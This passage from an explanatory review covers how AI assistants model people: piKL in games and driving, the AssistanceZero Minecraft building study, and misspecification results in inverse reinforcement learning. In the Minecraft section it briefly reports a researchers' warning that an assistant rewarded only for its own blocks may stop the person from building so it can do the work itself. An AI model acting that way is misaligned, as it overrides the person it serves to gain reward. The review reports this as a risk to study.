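| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The other two testers were newcomers, who scored zero with the experts or the baseline and an average of 10 with the new agent. Overall, both agents did better than the human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The difference between the agents was well within the margin of error. But the experts did far better with each other, probably because they knew the same conventions.

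In a longer comparison, experts alternated between the agents for up to 20 games each. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with the new agent and 21.2 over 111 games with the baseline. They reached the maximum of 25 in 32% of games with the new agent and 23% with the baseline. Neither difference was quite statistically significant (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058).

These results give only weak support for modelling skill with a range of λ. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the parts of their method separately, so any advantage may have come instead from the search during play or the preference for human moves. The simulated population also seems to have contained no real beginners, since even its weakest members scored well above the average in recorded human games. That fits the results, in which the method had a small, uncertain advantage with experts and none with beginners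 or intermediate players.

### Playing well while expecting others not to

An observer who considers a range of λ can also infer how skilled someone is. In the earlier chess example, suppose a player is equally likely to have λ = 0.5 or λ = 0.1. She plays A with probability 0.60 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so if she plays A, the probability that λ is 0.5 rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. If she plays C, it falls to 0.22. The calculation is the same as for inferring a goal, with skill in place of the goal.

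*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), uses a range of λ without this updating. When its agent, Diplodocus, plans a turn, each round of simulation draws a λ for every player from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Diplodocus then chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001. It therefore models its opponents as a mixture of skilled and habitual players, while playing close to its own best. It starts each turn with the same four values, whatever a player has done so far.

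Bakhtin and colleagues also used the penalty during self-play, so Diplodocus learned which positions are good when strong, human-like players continue from them. An agent trained only to beat a clone instead learns to rely on the clone's blunders, and the clone makes more serious blunders than people do.

Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

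| Agent (50 games each) | Average share of points | Elo rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, higher λ in training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, lower λ in training | 26% | 3 |
| Trained to beat a clone | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

No person who played more than two games had a higher average score than either Diplodocus agent. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

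The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't clearly distinguish Diplodocus from the agent trained to beat a clone. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The poor result for self-play is easier to trust, and it agrees with the difficulties self-play agents had with human partners in Overcooked.

### Human conventions on the road

Researchers have since applied the same idea to driving. *SPACeR* (2025) adds to self-play a penalty for departing from a pretrained model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data such a model needs. Their simulated drivers earned 1 point for reaching their destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with no penalty for driving there in reverse.

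Simulated drivers trained by self-play alone had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% when the other traffic followed recorded human routes. Penalising them for departing from a model trained to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate to 0.7%. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving had a rate of 1.6%. A model trained on only 30 minutes of data would drive badly by itself, but here it only had to guide self-play towards human conventions. The driving skill came from 20 billion steps of simulated practice.

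With the penalty, cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of cases instead of 0.6%. With only ten minutes of data, the total number of collisions was higher than with no data. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake for the new driver or take advantage of its caution. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore show that their drivers fit into recorded traffic better, but not how people would respond to them.

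### When the goal is known and one number describes the player

In all of these games, the program knows the objective. It can compute Q once and use it for every player, so predicting moves well is no evidence that a method can infer what someone wants. Laidlaw and colleagues later applied piKL in Minecraft to a setting where the goal is hidden. Even a game's official score may not exactly match what people want. Hu and colleagues note that experienced Hanabi players are especially excited about perfect games. At 24 points, such a player may take a risk for a perfect score that lowers the expected score, and a planner that maximizes only the expected score would rate this as a mistake.

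The clone learned from people who were often planning, so it reflects some of their planning as well as their habits. A high λ therefore means that someone plays like the average person in the records, not that they play without thinking. Like β, λ depends on the scale of the rewards, which is why useful values were around 0.001 in Diplomacy and 2 or more in Hanabi.

More seriously, λ forces a trade-off between matching a player's habits and matching her skill. A chess expert might play her favourite opening 90% of the time, although another is slightly better (a 53% chance of winning instead of 50%), yet never fall for simple traps. Suppose the clone gives a probability of 0.95 to her favourite opening and, later in the game, the same probability to a tempting capture that lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 40%. At λ = 0.04, the formula correctly predicts how often she plays her favourite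 opening, but also predicts that she will make the bad capture 61% of the time. At λ = 0.01, it predicts that she will almost always avoid the capture, but will play her favourite opening only 49% of the time, so no single λ fits both behaviours.

One remedy is to vary the amount of planning with the situation. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie to predict a person's next move and how long they will think about it. Allie then searches further in positions where it predicts people would think longer. In 7,483 online games against 2,412 people with ratings from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. The gap was much larger when Allie didn't search, or when it spread the same average amount of search evenly over all positions. The games tested whether Allie matched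 its opponents' strength, which it could do without making the moves they would make.

Another remedy is to store personal style separately from skill. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, keeps a recent version of the Maia clone unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its probabilities. The network sees how the chess engine Stockfish rates each of the clone's 16 most likely moves, and it can also use 32 numbers that describe an individual player. It adds an adjustment δ to the logarithm of each probability, which amounts to

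π(a) ∝ π0(a) × exp(δ(a)).

The design therefore keeps the multiplicative combination but replaces Q/λ with a learned correction. The correction needn't treat every loss of value alike, so the model could predict a player's favourite opening without also predicting the bad capture.

Without the personal numbers, the method reduced cross-entropy by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those between 2900 and 3000, and 22% above 3000. Gains below 2800 were under 1%, but this is weak evidence that those players calculate less, because Carlson supplied no engine ratings for their fast games, which made up most of the data. The result above 3000 comes from just 105 players. Known computer accounts, which had produced at least three quarters of the moves at that level, were removed. Any remaining cheats would make an engine seem to predict human moves better than it does, although predictions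 improved for 91% of the players.

The personal numbers reduced cross-entropy by only another 0.4% across all players rated above 2500, and by just over 1% above 3000. At this level, individual style does little to help predict a move once the model is given the player's rating and the position. Personal preferences may be unusually hard to find in chess, since a strong player who follows them instead of making good moves soon loses rating points. Someone building a house or cooking dinner has much more freedom to do it their own way.

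## Building houses in Minecraft: eight models of the human compared

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the combination of imitation and search used in games to building houses in the video game Minecraft. In chess, the rules define winning, but an assistant helping to build a house may have to work out what the house should look like. They made eight models of a human builder, some based only on planning, some only on imitation and some on both, and trained a separate assistant to work with each. No other study seems to have compared these approaches so directly in a task with a hidden goal.

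### A house only one player can see

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each containing one of ten block types, including air. At every step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. Counting every position and block type, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Both players have unlimited blocks. In another version, they have to collect blocks first, but that makes helping easier because an assistant can fetch materials without knowing anything about the house.

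The houses come from *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which released recordings of people building 2,586 houses of their own design. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing, so the assistant was tested on houses it had never seen. They put the number of possible goals at more than 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with four gems for CLIPS and eight dishes in the students' kitchen game. Nearly all of these arrangements of blocks look nothing like a house. Real houses are regular, so the assistant can use a few blocks of a wall or roof to make useful guesses about where the rest will go.

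Both players receive the same reward at each step:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

Here d(s, θ) is the fewest blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the goal house θ, and s′ is the state after both players have acted. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but its description matches this version.) A correct action earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point. If the assistant is 70% sure a block belongs in a certain place, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points from placing it. If it is less than 50% sure, it should expect to lose points.

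The reward doesn't count the person's effort. The assistant still has a reason to share the work, because each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 5%. A point earned 14 steps later is worth about half as much.

### Predicting the goal before acting

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The assistant easily learned to build houses it could see, but barely helped when the house was hidden. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The shared reward also depends on the other player, which makes it hard to tell which of the assistant's own actions were useful. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such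 an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play and tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and the objective. A building assistant isn't told the goal or what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both. The network uses the history of the game to estimate the probability of each block type in each space of the finished house, and of each action the person might take. It also estimates total future reward and suggests promising actions for the assistant.

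The tree search works much as it did in chess and Go, except that its suggested actions come from the network instead of the clone. In each simulated continuation, the search chooses a type of action for the assistant, such as placing a block, and then a position and material. It draws the person's action from the network's predictions and calculates the average reward under the network's prediction of the house.

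The assistant runs 100 of these continuations before each action in training and 20 when playing, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time.

The network updates its prediction of the house after every imagined action by the person. The search can therefore account for the value of waiting to see what the person does, which the short-sighted rule of Fern and colleagues cannot. However, the network predicts each space separately. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network gives each material a probability of 50% in every space, which doesn't capture that the blocks have to match. Once someone places the first stone, the assistant can still infer that the rest of the wall should be stone.

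The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated builder that imitated people. Human actions are the blocks the builder placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search while playing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

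Turning off search after training made no difference, so the search mainly helped train the network. In a separate test, an assistant whose network had no memory built no useful part of the house, while the full version built about 25%. The network also tended to fit its predictions to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for changing earlier predictions too much. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house, although the error margins of about 5 points overlap.

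### Eight simulated builders

Two of the eight human models used no human recordings. They learned only from reward, building houses alone with the blueprint in view. One used PPO with a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it roughly a Boltzmann planner, and the other used AlphaZero.

Three more models were behaviour clones, built from just 18 recorded games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half of the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the goal. The two could watch each other but not otherwise communicate. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

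To get more from so few recordings, Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped the materials in them, so that a stone wall might become a wooden one in both the blueprint and the builder's actions. This improved the clone's predictions but made it less likely to learn habits tied to a material, such as always starting with the stonework.

The last three models applied piKL to each of the clones, searching for actions that earn points while staying close to what the clone would do. The search assumes that the other player does nothing, even when that player is helping.

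In all six models based on recordings, the clone sees the blueprint, so the default policy is π0(a | s, θ), what people tend to do when they want this particular house. A builder who follows this default therefore still reveals a lot about the house, whereas the tea drinker's habit in the kitchen example revealed nothing about the goal because it was the same whatever the person wanted.

The table gives each model's cross-entropy on human actions, where lower is better, and the share of a house it built alone.

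| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
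| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone trained on all the games predicted single actions best. With natural logarithms, its cross-entropy of 1.89 means it typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. The matching piKL model gave about 14%, and AlphaZero about 0.1%. PPO did worse than random guessing among 20,000 equally likely actions, which would score 9.9.

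PPO's score doesn't rule out that builders plan, because a planning model that makes confident predictions scores very badly whenever it predicts the wrong building order. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the piKL models using human data but don't report doing the same for the planning models. A planning model with a lower β would have avoided the worst scores, though it still couldn't have predicted which wall a person prefers to build first.

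Over a whole house, the clones fell far behind people. After three minutes, people had built 25% of the house and the clone trained on all the games had built 9%, probably because its small errors accumulated. The planners were much too fast, building about 80% in the same time. The piKL model had built 26%, and it stayed fairly close to people until the end.

That match is less impressive than it looks. The constant c in piKL's search controls how closely the model follows the clone, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose its value partly to achieve the match.

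| Value of c | Cross-entropy, person alone | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 (chosen) | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 21% | 65% | 88% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Still, no setting of c made the model both much faster than the clone and better at predicting actions. In chess and Go, a little search did improve the predictions. The difference is probably because a chess position often has only a few good moves, while a builder has dozens of equally good places for the next block, and search cannot predict which one a person will choose.

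Adding search worsened predictions more when the person had help. For the models trained on all the games, search raised cross-entropy by 0.09 when the person built alone and by 0.21 when an assistant was present. The other two pairs of models show the same pattern. The search's assumption that the other player does nothing may explain the difference, since a real builder who sees someone digging the foundation can go and work on something else.

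### What the clone learned from five people

Knowing a builder's last action makes the next one much easier to predict. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the last action from the clone's input, cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.40. People in the two-step task also tended to repeat their last choice, but a builder has a practical reason to do so, because finishing a row of blocks is quicker than jumping between walls, so the gain in prediction doesn't show how much of the repetition is habit.

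The clone also uses earlier parts of the game, although the formal definition of the human policy uses only the current state and the goal. Without this memory, cross-entropy rose to 2.13. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory lets one model stand in for a mixture of people. The model could identify a slow or skilled builder from the first few minutes and adjust its predictions. It may also just keep track of which wall the person is working on. No number in the network corresponds to skill or habit, so we can't tell from the improvement which of these differs between people.

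Five people are a small sample for a model of builders in general. Laidlaw and colleagues used cross-validation, testing the clones on recordings left out of training. But unless they left out all of a person's games together, the clone's training data included other games by the same person. Its score would then partly reflect habits specific to these five builders, and it might predict a new builder less well.

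### Which builder trains the best assistant?

An assistant trained with a flawless builder might misinterpret an ordinary mistake. To test how well each assistant worked with unfamiliar partners, Laidlaw and colleagues paired all eight assistants with all eight human models for 100 games each.

Without an assistant, the median number of human actions across the eight models was 241. Assistants trained with the two planners reduced it to 227 (PPO) and 212 (AlphaZero). Those trained with clones reduced it to 190–204, and those trained with piKL to 176–182. The median share of the house completed stayed between 84% and 89%.

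The piKL assistants had an advantage in this comparison because three of the eight partners were piKL models. The next table shows the average reported number of human actions for each type of partner.

| Human model used to train the assistant | With the three clones | With the three piKL models | With the two planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 189 | 244 | 454 |
| PPO | 187 | 228 | 385 |
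| AlphaZero | 183 | 214 | 390 |
| Clone, solo games | 166 | 207 | 500 |
| Clone, assisted games | 161 | 194 | 433 |
| Clone, all games | 162 | 205 | 443 |
| piKL, solo games | 173 | 185 | 382 |
| piKL, assisted games | 159 | 180 | 373 |
| piKL, all games | 162 | 182 | 401 |

The assistants trained with piKL did about as well with clone partners as those trained with clones. They did clearly better with piKL partners and also saved the planners more work. Their advantage therefore doesn't come only from meeting familiar partners. Practising with a slow, error-prone clone may prepare an assistant poorly for a more competent builder, while practising with piKL seems to prepare it for both.

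The smaller differences, such as the order of the three piKL models, could easily be chance, because similar tests in the study had error margins of about 10 actions. The PPO builder is a special case because every assistant made it do more work than it did alone (401 to 537 actions, compared with 389). It could finish most of a house in three minutes, so the assistants had little to help with.

For their remaining tests, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL model of all 18 games. They based the choice on the model's predictions and building speed, and on how the assistant performed with other partners.

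### Sixteen people try the assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant in roughly the way companies train coding tools and chatbots. They had the clone build houses in 10,000 simulated games and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without seeing the blueprints. They then fine-tuned the network to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. With the piKL builder as its partner, this assistant reduced human actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179, or by 27%.

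The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to imitate, so its poor result is weak evidence about what fine-tuning could achieve with more data. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to give it a fair chance. They didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's outputs, because people would find it hard to judge whether a single step left was more helpful than a step up.

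In the main study, 16 people each built a house from the test set five times. After a practice round alone, they built it once more alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the fine-tuned assistant and once with a human expert. The researchers varied the order of these four rounds to balance the effects of practice, and told participants nothing about the assistants. The expert was Micah Carroll, who had earlier led the Overcooked study of behaviour cloning.

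Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only an improvement, which makes significance easier to reach. The block count doesn't include walking or waiting, and Laidlaw and colleagues report no figures on whether people finished sooner. They describe the assistant as nearly as helpful as the expert in one place and as much less helpful in another. The average rating of 3.1, close to the middle of the scale, supports the more cautious description.

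Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it had built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Breaking them made sense given the reward. Suppose the assistant had initially assigned each block in the top row a 60% probability of belonging there, so placing one was worth 0.2 points on average. If the correction lowers this probability to 10% for the whole row, breaking each remaining block is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average.

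The assistant also dug out a foundation after the person had marked its outline, and continued a roof that the person had started. It learned these responses, which nobody had programmed, by training with a simulated builder that never spoke and that planned as if working alone.

The participants had unusually clear goals because they saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game, as the five people in the recordings had. They could hide the blueprint or show only the blocks they could place next. It gave every person one complete goal from the start, as the model assumes. Someone designing their own house may decide on the roof only after seeing the walls, or keep a mistake because they like it. The study cannot show how well the assistant would help such a person, since its participants had no design decisions to make.

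It also provides only indirect evidence for piKL as a model of people. Participants didn't try an assistant trained with a clone or a planner, so we can't tell from their responses whether the choice of human model mattered to them. The fine-tuned assistant's low rating doesn't help answer this, because its whole training method differed from AssistanceZero's. In the simulations, piKL partners took only about 10% more actions with assistants trained with clones than with assistants trained with piKL, a difference that would be hard to detect with 16 people.

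### Follow-ups and alternatives

There appears to be no published replication of either the eight-model comparison or the human study. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, an undated company announcement, describes a public demonstration with the same basic design. People build in Minecraft alongside an assistant, and recordings of their games train updated versions. The company reports no measurements of how much the assistant helps. Zhang and colleagues tested the MindZero helper with 12 people in 2026, but they compared different helpers, not different models of the person.

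AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee for repeated games. The pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks as they play more rounds. Halving that average takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the partners share a source of random numbers. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

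These algorithms would be hard to apply to the building game. Their running time grows with the number of hidden states, and in Minecraft each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses would be a hidden state. They also prescribe how the human should learn, so the guarantee doesn't cover a builder who follows their own habits.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, to the aim of inferring a goal and working towards it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they argue that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish the task themselves when they should leave important decisions to the person. Their coding assistants instead maximise the person's empowerment, meaning the ability to bring about the changes they want. Heitzig and Potham proposed a similar aim. A simulated programmer solved difficult problems nearly three times as often with this method as with a fine-tuned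 baseline. The study didn't test an assistance game, so it doesn't show whether empowerment works better than one. The criticism would matter more in a building task where people design the house as they go.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to use assistance games to train chatbots. Each message would be an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass, some hidden from the person. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs the person hasn't noticed and to ask questions when a request is unclear.

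The simulated person in this plan would be a language model told to act out a task, perhaps with further training on real conversations, which makes it closer to a clone than to piKL. In Minecraft, the clone that best predicted people's next actions had built only half as much as people had after ten minutes. Similarly, a simulated user whose messages look realistic might still handle a long conversation quite differently from a real user.

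## When habit, preference and poor planning look the same

Someone who keeps reaching for the same side of a shelf may be acting from habit, may like what is kept there, or may want something else and be planning poorly. An assistant sees only the reaches, but the right way to help depends on the cause. The dispute over the two-step task involved the same problem, because a muddled plan can look like a habit.

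### Moving the tea

Suppose tea is on the left of the kitchen shelf, coffee is on the right, and a person who wants tea reaches left 85% of the time. An additive mixture with ν = 0.5 fits this exactly if its habit component predicts a left reach 80% of the time and its planning component 90%. A model of a planner with no habits who chooses correctly 85% of the time fits equally well. The robot cannot tell these two explanations apart, however many mornings it watches this person at this shelf.

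Now suppose someone swaps the tea and the coffee and tells the person. When acting from habit, the person still reaches left 80% of the time, but when planning, only 10% of the time, so the mixture predicts 45%. The planner without habits reaches left only by mistake, 15% of the time. The table adds three other explanations and gives the probability of reaching left under each.

| Explanation | Before the swap | First reach after the swap | Once the person has seen the swap |
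|---|---|---|---|
| Half habit, half planning | 85% | 45% | 45% |
| Planner who is correct 85% of the time | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| The same planner, but nobody mentioned the swap | 85% | 85% | 15% |
| Flawless planner who wants tea on 85% of mornings and coffee on the rest | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| Person who likes the left side and will drink either | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A single reach after the swap is only weak evidence about which model fits the person. A reach to the left is three times as likely under the mixture as under the informed planner, and a reach to the right is about 1.5 times as likely under the planner as under the mixture. If the robot starts with even odds, it needs 12 to 15 reaches on average before the odds favor one model by 20 to 1, and by then the old habit may have begun to fade.

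The swap also cannot separate some explanations. A planner who slips and a flawless planner who sometimes wants coffee reach left equally often, so the robot has to watch whether the person then puts the coffee back, which indicates a slip, or makes it, which indicates a preference. Forgetfulness can also look like habit. A planner who forgets the swap on three mornings out of seven reaches left 45% of the time, the same rate as the mixture. A reminder right before the reach should reduce the forgetful planner's rate to 15%, but it should have a smaller effect on someone acting from habit.

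### One policy, many planners and rewards

No rearrangement of the kitchen can distinguish between every pair of explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an assistant that knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The assistant still has to explain this behaviour in terms of a reward R and a planner p, and any pair that produces the behaviour fits the evidence perfectly.

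Take someone who always goes to the tea, wherever it is. At least three very different people would do this:

- a rational planner who wants tea;
- an anti-rational planner who hates tea and always picks the worst action;
- someone who wants nothing and follows the rule "go to the tea".

Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The reverse planner with the reverse reward therefore produces the original policy, (−p)(−R) = p(R). So for every explanation of a person's behaviour, another fits equally well in which the person wants the opposite. The rule-follower's planner ignores the reward and always returns the same policy, so it fits any reward. Unlike a habit of reaching left, the rule covers every layout of the shelf, so no swap can expose it.

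The wrong choice could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some possible reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Scientists often handle this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The rule-follower needs only the policy and a little extra code, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing two signs also takes very little code, so the tea hater is about as simple as the tea lover.

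The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic explanation is longer, and they support this with evidence that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational.

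Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the rule-follower, because following the rule takes no longer than computing the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the rule-follower but not the tea hater, whose planner and reward are each about as complex as the tea lover's.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, assumptions about rewards or planning that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann planner contains one because it requires β to be positive. In a one-step choice, changing the signs of both β and Q leaves exp(βQ) the same, so only this requirement excludes the tea hater. Asking the person what they want also depends on an assumption, because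 the answer is another action, and a tea hater who always chooses the worst option would ask for tea.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call makes sense either way, but her reasoning would show whether she expected to win or lose. The observer would still need to know what each step in that reasoning stood for.

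The argument proves that an assistant needs some assumption about how people plan, but it gives no reason to reject ordinary assumptions, like the idea that people tend to choose what they like. A sensible model that is slightly wrong is a more pressing danger for a designer.

### What a slightly wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which modelling errors an assistant with unlimited observations can tolerate. An assistant that assumes a Boltzmann planner will infer a reward that makes the right actions optimal, as long as the real person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

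With ν = 0.5, the kitchen mixture only just meets this condition. When coffee is on the right, a coffee drinker reaches right 55% of the time. If habit controls 60% of reaches instead (ν = 0.6), the figure falls to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 48%. Once ν exceeds 0.57, an assistant that ignores habit will conclude that this person wants tea, and more observations will make it more certain.

Learning how the person would rank every possible policy is a stricter standard than identifying the best actions. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other error. A model that assumes flawless choices tolerates no error under either standard. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong *discount rate* (how much less the person values later rewards) or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

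Those results classify an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error in the reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. This error can depend heavily on the person's goal. In the kitchen, if the person follows the mixture and the robot assumes a planner who is correct 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.01 for a tea drinker but 0.41 for a coffee drinker.

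Their first, discouraging result concerns actions that can vary continuously, such as the exact position of a hand. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like but leads the assistant to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who, under one goal, is extraordinarily likely to make exactly the movements that the assistant saw. These spikes in probability are so narrow that they hardly affect the overall divergence from the model. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to behave this way.

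Their second result gives a limit on the average error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL].

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter and θ* is the true one. The divergence is averaged over the situations the person meets, given their true goal. The limit requires the log probability of every action to curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising the reward for something has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. The limit is proportional to the average divergence. If c is 4 and the average divergence is 0.1, the expected squared error is at most 0.05.

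Hong and colleagues also give upper limits on the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these limits can be very loose. For someone with mistaken beliefs about what actions do, the divergence is at most 2|A|·R_max / (1 − γ)² times the size of the mistake, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, the multiplier is 4,000. The limit shrinks as the mistake does, but it guarantees little about any particular case.

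Their experiments are more reassuring. In small grid worlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An assistant that assumes expert flying could easily infer they were aiming for the crash site.

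To test this, Hong and colleagues trained a clone on the recordings and had the assistant infer the landing pad's position. The assistant modelled the human as an additive mixture that followed the clone with some probability and a near-perfect pilot otherwise. The inferred position became more accurate as the clone's share grew, with no sudden failures. However, the clone also served as the "true" human in this test, so a perfect model was always available, and the assistant had only one number to infer. The result is weaker evidence of how well this would work with a new player or on a task with many possible goals.

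### How should an assistant measure its mistakes?

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to squared distance as a measure of error. Doubling every reward leaves a person's choices between policies unchanged but can produce a large distance. A tiny reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving the curvature condition largely unexamined and for assuming that only one reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and describe a simple navigation problem where the curvature condition fails.

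Skalse and Abate prefer a measure that is 0 when two rewards rank every policy the same way and 1 when they are exact opposites. They prove that, by this measure, even the slightest error in the observed policy can lead to an almost completely wrong reward for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, such as the Boltzmann planner. In the kitchen, for example, someone who is almost indifferent between the drinks might reach for the tea 50.1% of the time. If the assistant records 49.9%, it infers the opposite preference.

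This mistake would hardly bother the person, who barely cares which drink they get. It scores as serious because the measure removes the scale of the reward before comparing. Skalse and Abate suggest that other measures might allow weaker guarantees. Their proof therefore rules out one strong kind of guarantee, but it does not show that an assistant will usually be wrong about things people care about.

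Their result on discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose picking up a cup earns 90 points and holding it costs 10 points at every later step. For someone who discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, the costs add up to 90, so picking up the cup is worth nothing overall and these rewards don't affect their behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.91, the costs come to about 101, so picking up the cup appears to lose 11 points. Watching the person can't reveal whether these rewards are part of what they want, but the rewards would strongly affect the decisions of an assistant that assumes 0.91. With larger rewards, a smaller error in the discount factor causes the same problem.

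A short list of goals can avoid this problem. Skalse and Abate (2022) note that if only one event earns a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. The robot that considers only tea and coffee is close to this case, but it loses this protection if the person came for a biscuit, which is not on its list.

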